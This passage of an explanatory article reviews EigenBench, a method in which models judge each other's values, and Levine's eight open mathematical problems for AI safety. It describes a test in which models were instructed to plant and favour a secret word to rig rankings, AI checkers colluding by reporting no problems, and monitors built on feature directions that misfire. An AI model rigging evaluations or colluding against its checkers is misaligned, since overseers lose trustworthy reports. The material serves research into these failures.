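A plain average of the rows would give A a score of 0.45 and B 0.55. EigenBench weights each judge by its own score, so the scores t must satisfy t = tT. For A, this means t(A) = 0.6 t(A) + 0.3 t(B), so 0.4 t(A) = 0.3 t(B). Since the scores add up to 1, t = (3/7, 4/7). A computer can reach the same answer by starting with equal weights and repeatedly multiplying by T, which takes A's score from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.435, 0.4305 and so on towards 0.4286.

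If the judge of each round appointed the model with the best answer as the next judge, A would be the judge three sevenths of the time in the long run. Google's PageRank uses the same mathematics to rank web pages, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

Finally, the method converts each score t to the Elo scale used in chess, using the formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Nt), where N is the number of models. A gets about 1473 and B about 1523. The plain average would have given 1482 and 1517, so weighting the judges widens the gap from 35 points to 50.

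### Results and checks

The main run compared eight models on three constitutions, with about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios for each. Chang and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves on every criterion from 1 to 7.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own kindness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
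| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Claude gave itself the lowest kindness rating but ranked third, while Grok gave itself the maximum rating and ranked sixth.

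A second run combined five models with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the model for 21%. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. Their 79% figure covers all variation other than differences between the models' averages, so it includes cases where a persona affects one model more than another.

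The scores also respond to deliberate changes. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of six small models on a constitution about being loving, at 1426. Its score rose to 1579 with the constitution in its prompt and to 1573 after training on it.

The ranking depends more on the scenarios than on the wording of the constitution. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and the standard deviation of each model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points. But when the scenarios for kindness came from conversations with AI assistants instead of AskReddit, Grok's score rose from 1468 to 1559, which moved it from fourth of five to second. Chang and colleagues call the scores "relatively consistent" across datasets, which seems generous because the scores in the eight-model run span only 116 points.

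Seven humans, including some of the paper's authors, each judged about 50 scenarios for comparison with the model judges. Chang and colleagues computed how each judge divided its trust among the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences. The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model. The average between humans includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those seven zeros it is about 0.366, so the models were somewhat closer to the humans than the humans were to one another.

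This is weaker support than it seems. The humans disagreed so much that their lenses averaged close to zero, where zero means no preference. A judge that treated all eight models alike might therefore also have been close to the humans, but Chang and colleagues don't report how close.

The other check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Turning the resulting ranking into the true one would take 12 swaps of adjacent models, out of a possible 105. A random ranking would come this close about once in 200,000 tries. The models' ranking put the four weakest models in the right order but placed Kimi K2 eighth when it should have been third.

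This shows that a group of models can identify its more accurate members without an answer key. It's less clear that the result carries over to kindness. On a science question, models that answer correctly agree with one another, while the others can be wrong in different ways, so agreement is a sign of accuracy. Models may agree about kindness simply because they had similar training.

### Do better-aligned models judge better?

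Weighting judges by their own scores makes sense only if a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of it. In their slides, Chang and colleagues call this the "key insight" for kindness. They are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge in a footnote that plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness.

*Notes on EigenBench*, a LessWrong post by a newcomer to the field, gives some possible exceptions. An excessively compliant judge might overrate other models' compliance because it tends to give high ratings when asked. A sophisticated judge could recognise excessive compliance without sharing it, and a well-meaning but weak judge could miss things. The post describes the first case as speculation, but it is right to distinguish having a trait from recognising it, since con artists, for example, are often excellent judges of who is trusting.

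The GPQA result doesn't settle this, because answering a science question and judging an answer to it draw on the same knowledge. A direct test would check whether models with higher kindness scores also agree more with human judges. The paper's human data could be used for a first attempt, though it comes from seven people who disagree with one another, which makes it a weak standard.

In the eight-model kindness run, the scores imply that Gemini's judgments counted about twice as much as Llama's, so no single judge dominated. Anyone who rejects the premise can use the same data and weight the judges equally.

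### Bias and cheating

Equal weights would not remove a bias that all the judges share. According to the notes on ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, systematic agreement among judges "still shows up as 'truth'". If every judge wrongly rates a gushing tone as kind, the gushing models will score highest and so gain more weight as judges.

ValueArena's own weighting may not help. According to its notes, trust in a judge depends on how often the judge agrees with the fitted ranking, not on how well it answers. This avoids assuming that kind models judge kindness well, but it rewards judges for conforming.

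As a partial remedy, Chang and colleagues propose giving humans a fixed share of the weight. In the two-model example, if a human divides trust 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of A and gets half the weight, A's score rises from 0.43 to about 0.65 and A overtakes B. But this requires human judgments for every constitution, and somebody has to choose the humans and how much weight they get.

Models may also favour their own answers. EigenBench hides names, but a model could recognise its own style, and it can judge pairs that include its own answer. In the two-model example, both models prefer their own answers, and B wins only because its preference is stronger. The effect is smaller in a larger group. If seven of eight models spread their trust evenly and the eighth gives itself a quarter of its trust instead of an eighth, its score rises from 1500 to about 1523. That increase is larger than the gap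 between first and third place for kindness.

The strength of this bias remains uncertain. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies confused it with another effect, because judges can seem to favour themselves on questions they answered incorrectly. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. A simple precaution would be to exclude each model from judging its own answers.

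Deliberate cheating is a bigger threat to a public leaderboard. Developers could teach their models to include a secret signal in their answers and to vote for any answer that contains it. Biologists call the evolutionary equivalent a greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others who have one. Chang and colleagues tested this by instructing copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to use and prefer the word "plebeian". They added up to five of these copies to a group of three honest personas.

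The cheats' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the honest personas' scores hardly changed relative to one another. But the cheats didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own kind. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the cheats would dominate the ranking once they were a majority. Whoever runs a leaderboard therefore has to control who joins the group of judges, which is more an administrative problem than a mathematical one.

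Even an honest and unbiased EigenBench score would be an average, so a model that answers 999 scenarios kindly and one disastrously would score almost as well as one that answers all 1,000 kindly. Much safety research looks for such rare disasters, including models that deceive their developers. Chang and colleagues reply that both kinds of research matter, that average behaviour has received less attention, and that it is especially important when many AI agents interact. The last point fits Levine's interest in cooperativeness as a property of societies of people and AIs. An average score is less useful for deciding whether a single agent is safe to put in charge of a power station.

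### Side effects of training a character

The most informative use of EigenBench so far has been to study how training a model towards one value affects its others. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) scored versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of 11 constitutions, on all 11. Training on a constitution raised the model's score on it by an average of 156 points. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, probably because the original model had already been trained to be helpful and harmless.

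Training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered the goodness score, even one about being loving. The version trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on a constitution describing misaligned behaviour, more than the 115 gained by the version trained on that constitution. Prompting the original model to be sarcastic didn't have this effect.

For three of the constitutions, the researchers combined each kind of training with each prompt. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. The split was nearly the reverse in the original EigenBench paper, where persona accounted for most of the variation and the model for the rest. The two results are compatible because the original paper compared general-purpose assistants, while these models were deliberately trained to differ. A loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, but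 a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model.

The sarcasm result warrants some caution because it depends on the constitution for which EigenBench's weighting makes least sense. *Side Effects of Character Training* acknowledges that a badly misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything, including misalignment. The researchers included three leading commercial models in every group to ensure some competent judges, and they suggest weighting judges equally for constitutions of this kind. Rescoring the existing judgments with equal weights would show whether the link between sarcasm and misalignment holds.

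## The open problems Levine offers mathematicians

Most of the eight open problems in Levine's invitation to mathematicians are about explaining why models behave as they do, whereas EigenBench only measures how they behave. He numbers the problems MAIS-01 to MAIS-08, after the Math for AI Safety repository that holds their full context. He sorts them by field so that logicians, probabilists, algebraists and analysts can each start from mathematics they know.

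### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play once and neither can see how the other will decide, game theory predicts that both will defect.

Programs can escape this, because each can read the other's source code before choosing. The simplest escape is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No other program can exploit it, but if two CliqueBots differ by even one space in their code, both defect.

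FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. As long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It's much less obvious what happens when FairBot meets itself, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on forever.

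Mihály Barász and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other. They used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P", then PA can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can prove the "if" statement because both programs would find any proof of P and then cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove P, so both FairBots cooperate.

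Applying the argument behind Löb's theorem directly to the FairBots helps show why this is not a trick. Logicians can write sentences that refer to their own provability, so let L be the sentence "If PA proves L, then both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L.
2. PA now has both L and the condition in L, so it proves that both FairBots cooperate.
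3. Each FairBot finds that proof, so both cooperate.

These steps show that if PA proves L, then both FairBots cooperate. That conditional is L itself, so the steps prove L. PA can carry out the same reasoning, so PA proves L, and therefore both FairBots cooperate.

A real program can't search forever. In 2019 Andrew Critch analysed a version that tries only proofs up to length k and defects if it finds none. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, and in MAIS-01 Levine asks how large that is. More generally, he asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of "if P is provable, then P". If the given proof has 1,000 symbols and the length grows as the square, the proof of P has a million symbols, which a computer can easily check, though not necessarily find. If the length doubles with every symbol, the number of symbols has 302 digits. Levine suggests that newcomers start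 by programming the search in a weak logical system and recording the smallest k at which two particular agents cooperate.

Cooperation between programs isn't always good for people. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, at the expense of the police. If one AI checks another's work, both might do better if the checker reports no problems. Levine warns that people may be unable to detect such collusion.

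With an upper bound on proof length, a designer would know what budget is enough for cooperation. Somebody trying to prevent collusion needs a lower bound, meaning a budget below which the agents can't collude. MAIS-01 covers both in principle, but a limit on proof search wouldn't stop two CliqueBots, or programs that simulate each other. Such a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time and otherwise run its opponent's code and copy the result. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and every program in it cooperates.

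The larger gap is between FairBot and the AI agents that companies use, which run on neural networks. One agent could have a complete copy of another's weights and still be unable to prove much about what it will do. For such cases Levine points to logical induction, a 2016 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns prices to statements nobody has proved yet. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. The method extends the betting idea behind Levine's work on coherent beliefs to reasoners with limited computing time.

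### Recovering learned features

A language model may have only thousands of dimensions in each layer, yet it seems to represent millions of concepts, or features. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which the network stores each feature as a direction, and these directions need only be roughly at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few are active at once.

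Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. To read a feature, one projects the network's current state onto that feature's direction. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, reading feature 1 gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. The same calculation gives the other readings:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
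|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The small network that Elhage and colleagues studied can clean up such readings by adding a constant to each and replacing negative results with zero. When features 1 and 2 are active, subtracting 0.31 recovers both exactly. When only feature 1 is active, the network identifies it correctly, but at a strength of 0.69 instead of 1. When features 1 and 3 are active, only feature 2 remains, though it is inactive. The interference is modest for neighbours, as Levine says, but for features on opposite sides of the pentagon it is large enough to make the network pick the wrong feature.

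More dimensions help a great deal, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Compressed sensing theory shows that if at most s of m features are active, a random arrangement in about a constant times s × ln(m/s) dimensions usually allows exact recovery. For a million features with ten active, that is about 115 times the constant.

This assumes that one knows the directions, but researchers studying a trained network have to find them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a list of directions and is trained to rebuild each state of the first network from a few of them. Its training adds a penalty equal to the total strength of the directions it uses.

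Merging features that often occur together can lower the penalty. Suppose two features at right angles are nearly always active together, each at strength 1. Using their true directions gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single direction halfway between them rebuilds the same state with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. In MAIS-03 Levine asks when the best solution recovers the true directions and when it merges them, depending on the angles between features, the amount of data, how many features are active, and how often they coincide. Older theorems guarantee recovery when the combinations of active features are varied enough, but the combinations in real networks are not varied enough.

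Merged features matter for safety because people want to monitor and control AI through such directions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in several publicly released chat models. Adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. Suppose researchers looked for a deception direction and found a mixture of deception and fiction, because the two often occur together in text. A monitor built on it would flag fiction as deceptive and miss some lies that don't resemble fiction.

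Researchers could use a solution to MAIS-03 to judge when to trust their tools, but only if networks store concepts as directions, as the problem assumes. Even a correctly recovered direction might only be correlated with a behaviour, so researchers have to change the direction and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Reaching the coin or moving right

The coin game that illustrates the Cornell group's work on AI motivations comes from a 2022 experiment. Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training and found that their agent had learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

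MAIS-08 shrinks the game to a line, where a small network learns by imitating perfect play. Levine asks for the probability that the network will move right when the coin is somewhere else. The answer may depend on the random starting weights, the size of the network, how often the coin moves during training, and how a programmer encodes the situation as numbers.

For the simplest players, which only take a weighted sum of their inputs, the encoding determines the outcome. Suppose the inputs are a constant B and a number D, which is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The player computes uB + vD and moves right if the result is positive. If the coin is always on the right in training, every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (B, 1) to the weights (u, v). After enough steps the starting weights hardly matter, and u and v are in the ratio B to 1.

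When the coin is on the left, the result is proportional to B² − 1. If B is 2, this is positive and the player runs away from the coin. If B is 1/2, it is negative and the player goes to the coin. The goal the player appears to have therefore depends on the size of B, a constant that carries no information.

When Levine wrote, nobody had a formula for the two-layer case, even when the network has width two and the coin never moves in training. A mathematician can therefore start on MAIS-08 with very few technical tools, but this case is far simpler than a commercial language model.

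Levine's main candidate for a general theory of which solution training finds is Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It measures how many of the weight settings near each solution have almost as low a loss. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and call a setting good if its loss is at most 0.0001. If the loss is a² + b², the good settings form a disc that covers about 0.008% of the square. If the loss is a²b², it is zero everywhere on both axes, and the good settings cover about 5.6% of the square.

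A Bayesian learner averages over all settings, giving more weight to those that explain the data better, so a solution counts for more when more of the settings near it fit almost as well. Watanabe proved that with n examples the expected error on new data is about λ/n, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the two axes.

But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the settings. Levine says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly cover gradient descent. He also acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee a network will learn the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut. Even if mathematicians fully connected the two kinds of learning, they might therefore find that training leads to the shortcut, "move right".

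### The other five problems

- MAIS-02: How many experiments does it take to work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, if each experiment reveals only one action?
- MAIS-04: How much performance must a small network give up to keep its features from interfering with one another?
- MAIS-05: When a network learns the multiplication table of a group, which of the group's irreducible representations (its basic building blocks) does it use, and with what probability?
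- MAIS-06: For networks that add numbers on a clock face, do the solutions with the smallest learning coefficient always use a readable method based on waves?
- MAIS-07: When a simple network learns in sudden steps, does some version of the learning coefficient rise each time the error drops?

MAIS-07 is an attempt to connect Watanabe's theory with gradient descent. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which appeared three months before the invitation, is closely related to MAIS-05. It proves that the training process it studies has no chance of settling at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Levine wants to know how often training reaches each possible solution.

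### How AI models helped to write the list

Levine had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers on AI safety, summarise them, and draft the invitation's sections in his style. He then edited the draft extensively. In July 2026 a later model, Claude Fable 5, wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night while he slept. He had another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, check whether each problem was open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting list for the repository.

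Levine chose the overall structure, but a model made at least the first judgment about which problems matter for safety. This is an odd division of labour for someone who wants mathematicians to supply the definitions because he thinks people should understand what they delegate.

During the audit, Sol noticed a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem about length-limited proofs while checking the problem that became MAIS-01, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Colomban Duclaux and colleagues have since used a purpose-built proof system to prove a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

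*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) weakens another of Critch's assumptions, that the work of checking a proof from inside the system, as in the first step of the FairBot argument, grows in proportion to the proof's length. The paper assumes only polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the length. Its theorem establishes that two copies cooperate above some threshold, but MAIS-01 requires a numerical value for that threshold.

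All eight problems were open on 13 September 2026, the date of Levine's invitation. Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs relevant to AI safety and publishes verdicts on proposed solutions to the MAIS problems. AI can now settle many well-posed problems quickly, so it is worth checking the atlas before spending months on one of the eight.

### Would solving them help?

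Levine announced the repository in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, where several commenters doubted that mathematicians could make much difference this way. One recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, had promoted alignment as a mathematics problem in about 2012 to 2014 and tried to break it into attractive pieces. MIRI later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. Another replied that alignment is more of a philosophical problem, about what minds are. This commenter thought that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving it, and that there is no feasible way to direct newcomers to the parts that matter.

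Levine concedes some of this. He calls preventing harm from AI only "in part" a mathematical problem, and leaves the questions of what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. He also treats the basic concepts as unfinished. The invitation describes an agent either as a maximiser of expected utility or as a predictor that acts to make its preferred predictions come true, and doesn't choose between the two. MAIS-07 even includes finding the right definition as part of the problem. But Levine says that a mathematical account of agency needs precise definitions of "goal" and "belief", and none of the eight problems includes defining either, so the philosophical objection still has considerable force.

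The complaint that alignment problems are ill-defined or intractable fits his list less well. The commenter who made it argued that programs are so varied that it is hard to prove much about them in general. The commenter also objected that some proposed problems concern things that don't exist, such as what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, so somebody must first decide what properties those things should have. The first difficulty applies to MAIS-01, which is about proofs about programs, but most of the other problems have small, definite starting cases. The first interesting case of MAIS-06 is a network with nine neurons that adds numbers modulo 5, and a mathematician could settle it without any theory of mind. The same commenter wanted problems that stay relevant to AI after somebody makes them tractable, and it is not yet clear that the small cases do.

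Another participant asked whether a neat mathematical problem had ever led anyone to take alignment seriously or produce obviously useful work. The FairBot theorem is a partial answer. It dates from roughly the period of MIRI's efforts, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-authored it. It led to Critch's work and much of what followed. This shows that attractive problems can produce good mathematics, but nobody has yet used the theorem to make a deployed AI system safer.

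Mathematicians can also come to AI safety by other routes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is setting up separately from Levine's repository. He joined because Tsimerman asked him and because the stakes seemed high enough that he wanted many people to think seriously about the risk. Tsimerman expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. Gowers points out that cutting the risk of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but nobody can measure a change that small, and by the same arithmetic, mathematicians whose work accidentally raised the risk by that much would cause as many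 deaths on average.

A lack of interest may not be the bottleneck. A mathematician leaving a postdoc for AI safety reported in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that the learning theory team at Resolution, a research organisation, had stopped taking applications because it had too many. A public list of problems lets people start without waiting for a job, though someone still has to judge whether what they prove is useful.
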